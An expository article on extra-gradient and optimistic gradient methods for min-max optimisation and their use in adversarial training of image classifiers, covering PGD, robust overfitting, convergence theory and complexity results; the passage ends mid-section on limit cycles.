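# Extra-gradient methods in adversarial training and how robust the resulting models are

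## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Adversarial training makes classifiers, usually neural networks that sort images into categories, withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. The trainer attacks each training image with the current network as the target, then adjusts the network to classify the attacked image correctly. This is a min-max problem, in which the trainer chooses network weights to minimize a loss and image changes to maximize it. Extra-gradient methods come from the theory of such problems. They take a trial step, compute a gradient there, and apply that gradient from the original point. Researchers have built several training procedures on this idea to try to make networks more robust. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

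### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that a classifier gets wrong, even though it classified the original correctly. The threat model defines which alterations are allowed. Usually the attacker knows the network's weights and can add any perturbation δ to an image x, as long as a chosen norm of δ is at most ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

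A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), which software usually rescales from 0–255 to 0–1. Under the standard ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every number by up to eight brightness levels. An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) sets this limit at 128/255 for CIFAR-10, which lets the attacker shift one number by about half its range. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 would produce a perturbation of length about 1.74, more than three times the limit.

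Both norms only approximate whether two images look the same to a person, and the approximation is imperfect at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated from a small study with human viewers that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. A perfect score on this benchmark is therefore not a sensible target.

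### Loss and accuracy

The network outputs a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Suppose there are three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Its probability is about 0.67 and the loss is about 0.41. A perturbation that swaps the first two logits lowers the probability to 0.24, raises the loss to 1.41 and changes the prediction to the second class.

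Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy has a stricter condition, which Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, write as

$$1-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

Here f_θ is the classifier with weights θ, y is the correct label, and the indicator **1** equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The model fails on an image if any perturbation in the allowed set causes an error. Searching the whole set is rarely feasible for a large network, so researchers run attacks and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This share is too high if the attacks find no successful perturbation for an image that has one. For this reason, the field relies on a common test, AutoAttack,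 and separately studies certified robustness, which is established by proof.

Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack can differ greatly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a wide residual network, a standard image architecture, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It got 95.2% clean accuracy but only 3.5% under a 20-step attack at ε = 8/255. In 2024, when the best models had about 100% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues set a robustness record of 74% under AutoAttack.

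### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that minimise the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation δ_i with the highest loss L for each training image x_i. The outer minimisation is the defence. If the inner maximum is small enough for a given image, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on it, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. Nobody knows the true maximum, because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks as a function of δ, so training uses an approximation.

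### FGSM and PGD

An early approximation is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and takes a single full-sized step, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL). This would be the exact answer if the loss were linear in the image, because the loss would then be highest at the corner of the ℓ∞ box given by the signs of the gradient.

The loss is often far from linear over a distance of 8/255, and a network can adapt to the one-step attack without becoming robust. After Mądry and colleagues trained their wide network on FGSM examples, it correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-attacked test images and 90.3% of clean ones, but 0.0% of images perturbed by a multi-step attack.

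That multi-step attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name refers to descent on the negative loss, so the loss itself goes up.) It starts from a random perturbation δ⁰ inside the allowed set and repeats

$$\delta^{t}=\mathrm{proj}\big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\big)$$

where α is the step size and proj clips every entry of δ back into the range from −ε to ε. Implementations also keep the altered image within the valid range of pixel values.

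With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, suppose one number in the image is originally 120/255 and the random start sets its δ to +7/255, making its current value 127/255. If the gradient is positive, the step takes δ to +9/255, which is over the limit, so the projection returns it to +8/255 and the new value is 128/255. If the gradient is negative, δ goes to +5/255 and needs no projection. Only the sign of the gradient matters, not its size. The attack updates all 3,072 numbers at once, then computes a new gradient at the new image. Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, so the attack can cross the whole box, which is 16/255 wide, from any starting point.

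To test how close PGD gets to the true maximum of the loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The local maxima it reached were far apart but had very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that any attack using only gradients would do little better, though they conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. The number of steps still matters, as their PGD-trained wide network kept 50.0% accuracy against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20.

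### One training iteration and its cost

With a 10-step attack, a single iteration of PGD adversarial training runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labelled images and a random starting perturbation for each.
2. Run the network forward to get the loss and backward to get the gradient with respect to the images, then update and project the perturbations. Do this ten times with the weights fixed.
3. Run the network forward on the finished adversarial examples and backward to get the gradient with respect to the weights.
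4. Move the weights one step against that gradient and discard the perturbations.

That makes 11 forward-backward passes, compared with 1 in ordinary training. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the general count as T + 1 for a T-step attack, and notes that the total computation can be higher still if robust training needs more epochs (passes over the dataset). Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps, so they needed 8 passes. Their CIFAR-10 training took about four days on a Titan X graphics card, according to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019).

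Passes are a slightly crude measure of computation, because the attack needs no gradients for the weights and so its passes involve less arithmetic than a full training pass. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an iteration with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal one. Some methods use fewer passes. The "free" training in *Adversarial Training for Free!* takes the image gradient and the weight gradient from the same backward pass, and trains on each batch several times in a row so that the perturbations can build up. Extra-gradient methods tend to need more passes, since a second gradient normally requires at least one more.

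Adversarial training raised the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 treats the perturbation as a constant and differentiates with respect to the weights alone. This looks suspicious, because the worst perturbation depends on the weights and will shift as soon as they change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, supplies the justification. Write φ(θ) for the maximum loss over allowed perturbations of one image. If the loss is smooth in the weights and exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

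$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{*}),y\big)$$

If the attacker finds the worst perturbation δ* exactly, the trainer can hold it fixed and use the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Although δ* shifts as the weights change, this shift doesn't affect the gradient because δ* maximizes the loss, so small allowed changes to it don't increase the loss to first order.

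Neural networks break these conditions in several ways. Many contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and so put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues regard this as harmless, since training practically never lands exactly on a kink. A more serious problem is that PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly, so the theorem "does not strictly apply", as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows how this can make training fail, using a one-layer ReLU network with squared loss and a single data point, input 0 and target 0. The worst allowed input is 1, but 0 is also a stationary point. If the attack stops there, the weight gradient is zero and training stalls. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is still the true maximum over some smaller set of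 perturbations, so a weight step computed there makes progress against that smaller set.

Even training on an exact worst perturbation may fail to reduce the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had concluded from the theorem that stepping against the gradient at any such perturbation reduces this loss, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample in which the step increases it at any learning rate. The problem arises when perturbations tie for worst. Suppose a network has two weights and two tied perturbations, with weight gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 1). A small step of length η against the first gradient lowers the first loss by η but raises the second by 2η, so the worst-case loss rises. Mixing the gradients in proportions 0.7 and 0.3 gives (0.1, 0.3), and a small step against that mixture lowers both losses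 equally.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, which searches for such a mixture over a finite set of adversarial examples, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. On CIFAR-10, it increased robustness faster early in training. Yet despite the error in the corollary, plain PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer. Latorre and colleagues admit that current theory cannot explain why.

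### TRADES and MART

Two variants of the loss recur as baselines. TRADES, introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), adds the cross-entropy on the clean image to a weighted penalty for the gap between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. Its attack maximises that gap. MART, introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020), uses a strengthened cross-entropy on the perturbed image and weights the gap penalty by one minus the probability the network assigns to the correct class on the clean image. This gives the most weight to images the network already gets wrong.

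The penalty weight in TRADES controls the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 6, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 49.14% to 56.61% and clean accuracy fell from 88.64% to 84.92%. They also constructed an example in which inputs lie on a line and the correct label flips every ε. A classifier that labels every clean input correctly has zero robust accuracy, because a perturbation can always move an input to where the opposite label is correct. A classifier that always answers "positive" scores 50% on both clean and robust accuracy.

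### Robust overfitting

Longer training rarely hurts test accuracy in ordinary deep learning, but it can hurt robust accuracy in adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on test images jumps just after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, even as the network keeps improving on attacked training images. They named this robust overfitting. One training run therefore yields two quite different models: the best checkpoint, saved when measured robust accuracy peaked, and the last checkpoint, from the end of training. The table shows accuracies under PGD attack, converted from the error rates Rice and colleagues reported. The final column averages the last five epochs.

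| Dataset | Threat model | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Smoother learning-rate schedules and larger networks did not remove the decline. Weight penalties and data augmentation at best reduced it, and no remedy used alone worked better than early stopping. Only early stopping combined with extra unlabelled images worked clearly better than early stopping alone.

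Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last is therefore nearly useless for measuring progress. On the same architecture and against the same 20-step attack, the best checkpoint of plain PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the best figure reported for TRADES. In their own run of TRADES, Rice and colleagues saw robust accuracy peak at 55.9% and end at 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all the gains that newer algorithms had shown over PGD training.

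Picking the best checkpoint by its test score is also a mild form of cheating. Rice and colleagues avoided it by setting aside 1,000 training images and using those to decide when to stop. On a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen by test score.

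## How the extra-gradient step works

Gradient descent-ascent is the simplest method for a min-max problem. The minimising player takes a step down its gradient while the maximising player takes a step up its own, both starting from the current point. The method fails on a game that looks trivial:

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{y}\ xy$$

Here x and y are single numbers, not an image and its label. The solution is (0, 0), because when y = 0 no change in x can lower the product, and when x = 0 no change in y can raise it. This makes (0, 0) a saddle point, a point where neither player can gain by moving alone.

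### Why gradient descent-ascent spirals outwards

The gradient of xy is y with respect to x, and x with respect to y. A step of size η therefore gives

$$x' = x-\eta y,\qquad y' = y+\eta x$$

When we square and add these, the cross terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel:

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

From (1, 0) with η = 0.5, the players go to (1, 0.5) and then to (0.75, 1). The squared distance from the solution rises from 1 to 1.25 and then to 1.5625. After ten steps the squared distance is 1.25¹⁰, so the distance is about 3.05.

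Each gradient step is at right angles to the line from the current point to the solution. It therefore follows the tangent of a circle centered on the solution and ends outside that circle. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral but can't reverse it. Korpelevich (1976), in *The Extragradient Method for Finding Saddle Points and Other Problems*, noted that on bilinear games (those linear in each player's variables) the gradient method doesn't converge for any step length, apart from degenerate cases.

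Limiting the players' range doesn't help either. Suppose we clip both players' values to between −1 and 1, as PGD does with perturbations. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.5, the players then cycle, returning to exactly (1, 0) every 14 steps. Another option is to let y respond to the new value of x instead of the old one. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that this keeps the players within a bounded distance of the solution, but they still don't approach it.

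### The trial step

The extra-gradient method uses a descent-ascent step only to find a look-ahead point. From (1, 0) with η = 0.5, that point is (1, 0.5), where the gradient is 0.5 for x and 1 for y. The method applies those gradients from the original point, so x falls to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and y rises to 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The squared distance from the origin drops from 1 to 0.8125.

The update must start from the original point. Applying the same gradients from the look-ahead point would be a second step of descent-ascent and would end at (0.75, 1).

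For a general starting point, the look-ahead point is (x − ηy, y + ηx), and the update is

$$x' = x-\eta(y+\eta x)=(1-\eta^2)x-\eta y$$
$$y' = y+\eta(x-\eta y)=(1-\eta^2)y+\eta x$$

The cross terms cancel again, which leaves

$$x'^2+y'^2=\big[(1-\eta^2)^2+\eta^2\big](x^2+y^2)=(1-\eta^2+\eta^4)(x^2+y^2)$$

With η = 0.5 the factor is 0.8125, and after ten steps the distance is about 0.35. The factor is below 1 for every η between 0 and 1 and reaches its minimum of 0.75 at η ≈ 0.71. At η = 1 the players circle at a constant distance.

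The update adds two terms to descent-ascent, −η²x and −η²y, which pull both players towards zero. Plain descent-ascent would make exactly the same moves on the game xy + (η/2)(x² − y²), which has the same solution but curves upwards in x and downwards in y. In effect, the trial step adds this curvature to the original game.

### The general algorithm

Korpelevich published the method in a Soviet journal of mathematical economics, with linear programming and matrix games among the applications. To write it for any smooth function f, collect both players' variables in one vector z = (x, y) and both gradients in F(z) = (∇ₓf, −∇ᵧf). The minus sign means that each player improves by moving along −F. One iteration is

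$$\bar z_k = P\big(z_k-\eta F(z_k)\big),\qquad z_{k+1}=P\big(z_k-\eta F(\bar z_k)\big)$$

where P is the projection, which returns the nearest allowed point. For an ℓ∞ limit, this is the same clipping as in PGD. The look-ahead point z̄ₖ has no further use once the method has computed the gradient there. Each iteration needs two gradient evaluations, twice as many as descent-ascent.

### An approximation of the implicit step

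The update has a natural interpretation in terms of an older method, the proximal point method, whose step uses the gradient at the point where the step will end:

$$z_{k+1}=z_k-\eta F(z_{k+1})$$

This step is implicit: z_{k+1} appears on both sides, so the method has to solve an equation to find it. In the xy game the solution is simple. With η = 0.5, the step goes from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.4). In general, each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1/(1 + η²), which is below 1 for any step size. For a neural network, solving such an equation at every step would take far too much computation.

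One way to approximate z_{k+1} is to guess its value, put the guess into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. If the first guess is the starting point (1, 0), the next three are (1, 0.5), (0.75, 0.5), and (0.75, 0.375), and the guesses approach (0.8, 0.4). Gradient descent-ascent stops after one round, and extra-gradient stops after two.

The second round brings the step much closer to the implicit one. The implicit factor expands to 1/(1 + η²) = 1 − η² + η⁴ − …, which matches the extra-gradient factor through the η⁴ term, whereas the descent-ascent factor, 1 + η², has the wrong sign on η². *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) showed that for any smooth function, convex or not, the extra-gradient step differs from the implicit one by an error that vanishes faster than η². This makes a single step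 accurate but doesn't by itself guarantee that the whole run converges.

Nemirovski proved in *Prox-Method with Rate of Convergence O(1/T) for Variational Inequalities* that, with a suitable step size, two rounds are enough to keep the convergence guarantee of the implicit method, so further rounds add little.

*RAMPAGE* (Luo, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) treats the step as numerical integration, with the look-ahead gradient as a one-point estimate of the average gradient along a line segment. The estimate is exact when F is linear, as in the xy game, but biased when F is nonlinear. The paper's variant averages the gradients at two random, symmetrically placed points on the segment, which requires a third gradient evaluation. In small-scale tests, it stayed stable at step sizes about 6–26% larger than extra-gradient could handle.

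### What the theory guarantees

Korpelevich's theorem covers convex-concave functions, whose graph curves upwards or is straight in x for any fixed y, and curves downwards or is straight in y for any fixed x. The allowed sets must be closed and convex, and a saddle point must exist. There must also be a constant L such that F changes by at most L times the distance moved. If the step size is below 1/L, the method then converges to a saddle point. The proof rests on an inequality that holds for every saddle point z*:

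$$\|z_{k+1}-z^*\|^2\le\|z_k-z^*\|^2-(1-\eta^2L^2)\,\|z_k-\bar z_k\|^2$$

So the distance to the solution falls at every iteration by an amount that depends on the length of the trial step. Convexity and concavity ensure that −F at the look-ahead point never points away from the solution. The bound on L keeps the gradient from changing too much between the current point and the look-ahead point. In the xy game, L = 1 and the trial step is η times the current distance to the solution. Both sides of the inequality then equal 1 − η² + η⁴ times the current squared distance, so the inequality can't be improved in general.

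Descent-ascent needs a stronger condition to converge, such as strict curvature in both players' variables. Korpelevich found no advantage in the extra gradient for ordinary minimisation of a convex function, because the plain gradient method already converges with steps up to 2/L.

The theorem gives no convergence rate except on bilinear games with a unique solution, where convergence is geometric, as in the example. In 2004, Nemirovski proved a general rate for the gap, which is the total amount the two players could still gain by changing their choices separately. On bounded sets, the gap at the average of the look-ahead points is at most a constant divided by the number of iterations, so doubling the iterations halves the bound. In *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019), Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil extended this kind of guarantee to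 unbounded problems, measuring how far the function value at the averaged point is from the value at the saddle point.

Lee and Kim, in *Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, report that no method using only gradients can improve on the order of the 1/k rate for the gap. The known rate for the final point, rather than the average, is slower, at 1/√k. Their method adds anchoring, a gradually weakening pull back towards the starting point. This gives it a better worst-case rate for the size of the gradient, but doesn't make it faster on every problem. On the xy game from (1, 0) with step 1, it gets to distance 0.2 from the solution in ten iterations. But its distance then falls only in proportion to 1/k, and plain extra-gradient with step 0.5 has overtaken it by iteration 26.

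### The optimistic gradient method

The second gradient evaluation is expensive when F involves a large network. The optimistic gradient method, which goes back to Popov (1980), in *A modification of the Arrow–Hurwicz method for search of saddle points*, avoids it by taking the trial step with an old gradient:

$$\bar z_k=P\big(z_k-\eta F(\bar z_{k-1})\big),\qquad z_{k+1}=P\big(z_k-\eta F(\bar z_k)\big)$$

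The method stores the gradient from the last look-ahead point and reuses it, so each iteration computes only one new gradient. Gidel and colleagues rediscovered the scheme and called it extrapolation from the past. Without projection, the look-ahead points follow a rule of their own:

$$\bar z_{k+1}=\bar z_k-2\eta F(\bar z_k)+\eta F(\bar z_{k-1})$$

This update doubles the current gradient and subtracts the previous one, giving 2F(z̄ₖ) − F(z̄ₖ₋₁). If the gradient is changing steadily, this combination predicts its next value, so the method also approximates the implicit step.

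The table shows all four methods on the xy game from (1, 0) with η = 0.5. The optimistic method has no earlier gradient at the start, so its first step is a descent-ascent step.

| Method | New gradients per iteration | Distance after 1 iteration | Distance after 10 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent-ascent | 1 | 1.12 | 3.05 |
| Extra-gradient | 2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Optimistic gradient | 1 | 1.12 | 0.24 |
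| Implicit (proximal point) | solves an equation | 0.89 | 0.33 |

The optimistic method does best partly because 0.5 happens to be its ideal step size on this game. It diverges at step sizes above about 0.58, while extra-gradient converges at any step size below 1. Its general guarantees are similar to extra-gradient's. Mokhtari and colleagues' 1/k rate covers both, and Gidel and colleagues proved geometric convergence for functions that curve strictly in both players' variables.

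### What random minibatches do

All of this assumes exact gradients. Deep learning computes each gradient on a minibatch, a small random sample of the training data, so F is noisy. In ordinary minimisation, smaller steps gradually average out the noise, but in a min-max problem it can prevent convergence altogether.

Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, added random noise of variance σ² to one player's gradient in the xy game. If Eₖ is the expected squared distance from the solution after k extra-gradient steps, then

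$$E_{k+1}=(1-\eta^2+\eta^4)\,E_k+(1+\eta^2)\,\eta^2\sigma^2$$

With a constant step size, E settles where the shrinkage and the noise balance, at σ²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²), or about 1.67σ² for η = 0.5. Reducing η lowers this level towards σ² but never below it, because the pull towards the solution and the noise both scale with η². When minimising a simple bowl-shaped function, the pull scales with η instead, so smaller steps bring the error towards zero. Hsieh and colleagues proved that no schedule of step sizes brings E to zero, however small the noise. The optimistic method has the same weakness, since for small steps its pull on this game is also about η².

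Their remedy is to give the trial step and the update different sizes, γ and η. The pull then scales with γη and the noise with η², so the pull outweighs the noise if γ stays large while η shrinks. They proved convergence on this game when, for example, γ shrinks as 1/t^0.1 and η as 1/t^0.9, where t counts iterations.

Sampling can even make the players diverge. Chavdarova, Fleuret and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient*, constructed an example that, in its simplest form, consists of n separate xy games. Each minibatch reveals the gradients for a fraction p of them, and the trial step and the update use independent minibatches. A game that is in both minibatches gets a proper extra-gradient step. A game that is only in the update's minibatch gets a plain descent-ascent step, which moves it away from the solution. The expected squared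 distance changes by the factor

$$1-p+p\big[(1-p)(1+\eta^2)+p(1-\eta^2+\eta^4)\big]$$

For p = 1 this is 1 − η² + η⁴, but for p = 1/2 it is 1 + η⁴/4. The method diverges for any step size if each minibatch contains half the data or less, and minibatches in deep learning are usually far smaller than that.

Using the same minibatch for both gradients would fix this example, since every sampled game would get a complete extra-gradient step. However, Chae, Yun and Kim (2025) proved in *Stochastic Extragradient with Flip-Flop Shuffling & Anchoring* that the same-minibatch version can diverge when the whole objective is convex-concave but its individual terms are not. Reshuffling the data before each pass, as practitioners normally do, doesn't prevent this. Their method goes through the data in random order, then in the reverse of that order, and then moves to a point between where the double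 pass started and where it ended. With that last step, they could prove convergence.

Chavdarova and colleagues instead reduce the noise by occasionally computing the gradient on the full dataset and using it to correct the minibatch gradients. Chae and colleagues point out that such corrections have worked surprisingly poorly in training neural networks.

A weaker guarantee does survive the noise. If the allowed sets are bounded and the problem is convex-concave, the average of the look-ahead points still approaches a solution as long as the step size is small enough for the length of the run. For T iterations, Gidel and colleagues give these bounds on the expected gap:

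$$\text{extra-gradient: }\ \frac{R^2}{\eta T}+\frac{7}{2}\eta\sigma^2\qquad\quad \text{optimistic: }\ \frac{R^2}{\eta T}+\frac{13}{2}\eta\sigma^2$$

R is the largest distance between two allowed points. The noise term in the optimistic method's bound is almost twice as large, but each iteration takes half as much computation. Averaging relies on convexity, so it is less useful for neural network weights.

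### Generative adversarial networks

Extra-gradient methods entered deep learning through generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator to produce realistic images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. The two networks have opposing objectives, and their training was notorious for oscillating. Two papers at a 2019 conference proposed extra-gradient steps as a remedy, one by Gidel and colleagues and the other by Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues (2018), *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems*. Despite its title, the second paper is mainly about the version that computes two gradients per iteration.

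Gidel and colleagues combined the trial step with Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales the gradient for each weight. They trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and measured the inception score, an automatic rating of image quality and variety where higher is better. With a residual network as the generator, the score rose from 7.51 for ordinary Adam to 7.90 with the extra-gradient step, and to 8.47 when they also averaged the weights over training. An optimistic version of Adam scored 7.98 without averaging and 8.18 with it. Every method made 500,000 generator updates, so the extra-gradient version computed twice as many gradients as ordinary Adam with simultaneous updates. Gidel and colleagues did not prove that the combination with Adam converges.

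Mertikopoulos and colleagues tested similar additions to existing optimisers on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They also proved convergence for some problems that are not convex-concave, though a follow-up note, *On the modes of convergence of Stochastic Optimistic Mirror Descent (OMD)* (2019), corrected how they had stated their claims.

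## Whether the theory applies to neural networks

The strongest guarantees for extra-gradient methods assume a convex-concave problem, but adversarial training of a neural network is nonconvex-nonconcave. The loss has many valleys as a function of the weights and many peaks as a function of the perturbation.

### Why the general problem is intractable

A nonconvex-nonconcave problem may have no saddle point. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) give the example (x − y)², with x and y both between 0 and 1. The minimising player gains by moving x to match y, and the maximising player gains by moving y away from x, so at every pair of values at least one of them can improve. They also prove that deciding whether a problem has an approximate saddle point is NP-hard.

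A more modest target is a point where neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by moving a short distance. If that distance is short enough for the given ε, such a point always exists, and finding one is equivalent to finding a point that a step of projected descent-ascent barely changes. Daskalakis and colleagues showed that this search is PPAD-complete. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm for them. The most famous example is computing a Nash equilibrium.

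They also proved a lower bound for algorithms that can only query the function and its gradient. In the worst case, the number of queries is exponential in at least one of the dimension, 1/ε, and the constants that bound the function's slope and curvature. Minimisation is far easier. Projected gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum with a number of queries proportional to 1/ε, and it can't cycle because each step lowers the function's value. A min-max problem has no such measure of progress, because the two players try to move the function's value in opposite directions.

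The 2020 proof didn't cover adversarial training because it needed constraints that make one player's allowed choices depend on the other's. In adversarial training, the limit on a perturbation doesn't depend on the network's weights. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, closed this gap by proving that the problem remains PPAD-hard when every variable ranges freely between 0 and 1.

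These are all worst-case results, and their proofs build functions that encode other hard problems. They rule out an efficient method that works for every smooth function, so a convergence theorem has to assume some structure beyond smoothness. An efficient method could still work on a particular network.

### The weak Minty condition and EG+

As before, F(z) = (∇ₓf, −∇ᵧf), and in a convex-concave problem −F never points away from a solution z*. The Minty condition assumes only this property, without convexity. Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, relaxed it further. Their weak Minty condition requires some z* with

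$$\langle F(z),\,z-z^*\rangle\ \ge\ -c\,\|F(z)\|^2\qquad\text{for all } z$$

where the angle brackets are an inner product and c ≥ 0 is a constant. (They write c as ρ/2, while later papers write it as −ρ.) The direction −F may now point away from z*, but only to a limited degree, and less so where the gradient is small. Setting c = 0 gives back the ordinary Minty condition.

Their method, EG+, is the extra-gradient method with a long trial step and a shorter update:

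$$\bar z=z-\gamma F(z),\qquad z'=z-\alpha\gamma F(\bar z),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1$$

A short calculation shows why unequal steps help. Suppose F changes by at most L times the distance moved, and γ is at most 1/L. Then F(z̄) differs from F(z) by at most ‖F(z)‖, which implies that their inner product is at least half of ‖F(z̄)‖². Combining this with the weak Minty condition at the look-ahead point gives

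$$\|z'-z^*\|^2\le\|z-z^*\|^2-\alpha\gamma\big[(1-\alpha)\gamma-2c\big]\,\|F(\bar z)\|^2$$

The distance to z* falls as long as (1 − α)γ is greater than 2c. A longer trial step or a smaller α therefore allows a larger c. Ordinary extra-gradient has α = 1, so it allows no positive c.

Diakonikolas and colleagues used γ = 1/L and α = 1/2 and proved convergence for c below 1/(8L). Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, extended this to any c below 1/(2L), provided α is less than 1 − 2cL. They also constructed problems on which the method fails when α is at or above that limit. Their version allows constraints, which the original EG+ did not. Adversarial training needs constraints for its perturbations.

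A small game from Lee and Kim illustrates the limit:

$$f(x,y)=-\tfrac{1}{6}x^2+\tfrac{2\sqrt2}{3}\,xy+\tfrac{1}{6}y^2$$

The game's objective curves the wrong way for both players, downwards in x and upwards in y. Here L = 1 and c = 1/3, so α must be less than 1/3. With a trial step of 1, each iteration multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 2.78 for α = 1, by 1.22 for α = 1/2 and by 0.93 for α = 1/6, so only the last of these converges. Ordinary extra-gradient diverges on this game at any step size.

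The example also shows that convergence doesn't guarantee a good solution. Both gradients are zero at the origin, so it is a stationary point, but it isn't a saddle point because the minimising player can lower f by changing x in either direction, and the maximising player can raise it by changing y. The weak Minty condition only ensures convergence to a stationary point, which may be a poor choice for both players.

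### The fast extra-gradient method

Under the weak Minty condition, the smallest gradient that EG+ has met after k iterations is at most a constant divided by √k. Lee and Kim's anchored method, called fast extra-gradient (2021), improves this to

$$\|F(z_k)\|\ \le\ \frac{2\,\|z_0-z^*\|}{(1/L-2c)\,k}$$

To make the upper bound on the gradient size ten times smaller, EG+ needs a hundred times as many iterations, while the fast method needs ten times as many. On the game above, the fast method's bound after k iterations is 6/k times the starting distance.

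The faster rate requires a stronger assumption, called negative comonotonicity:

$$\langle F(z)-F(w),\,z-w\rangle\ \ge\ -c\,\|F(z)-F(w)\|^2\qquad\text{for all } z,w$$

This inequality has to hold for every pair of points, whereas the weak Minty condition only compares each point with one solution. Setting w = z*, where F is zero, turns the inequality into the weak Minty condition. Lee and Kim's result covers unconstrained problems. *Accelerated Single-Call Methods for Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2022) later achieved a 1/k rate for a class of constrained problems with only one new gradient per iteration.

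### Limit cycles

Without such assumptions, extra-gradient methods can circle forever, even on a problem that is almost identical to the xy game. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, add a small term to that game:

$$xy+\varepsilon\Big(\tfrac12 y^2-\tfrac14 y^4\Big)$$

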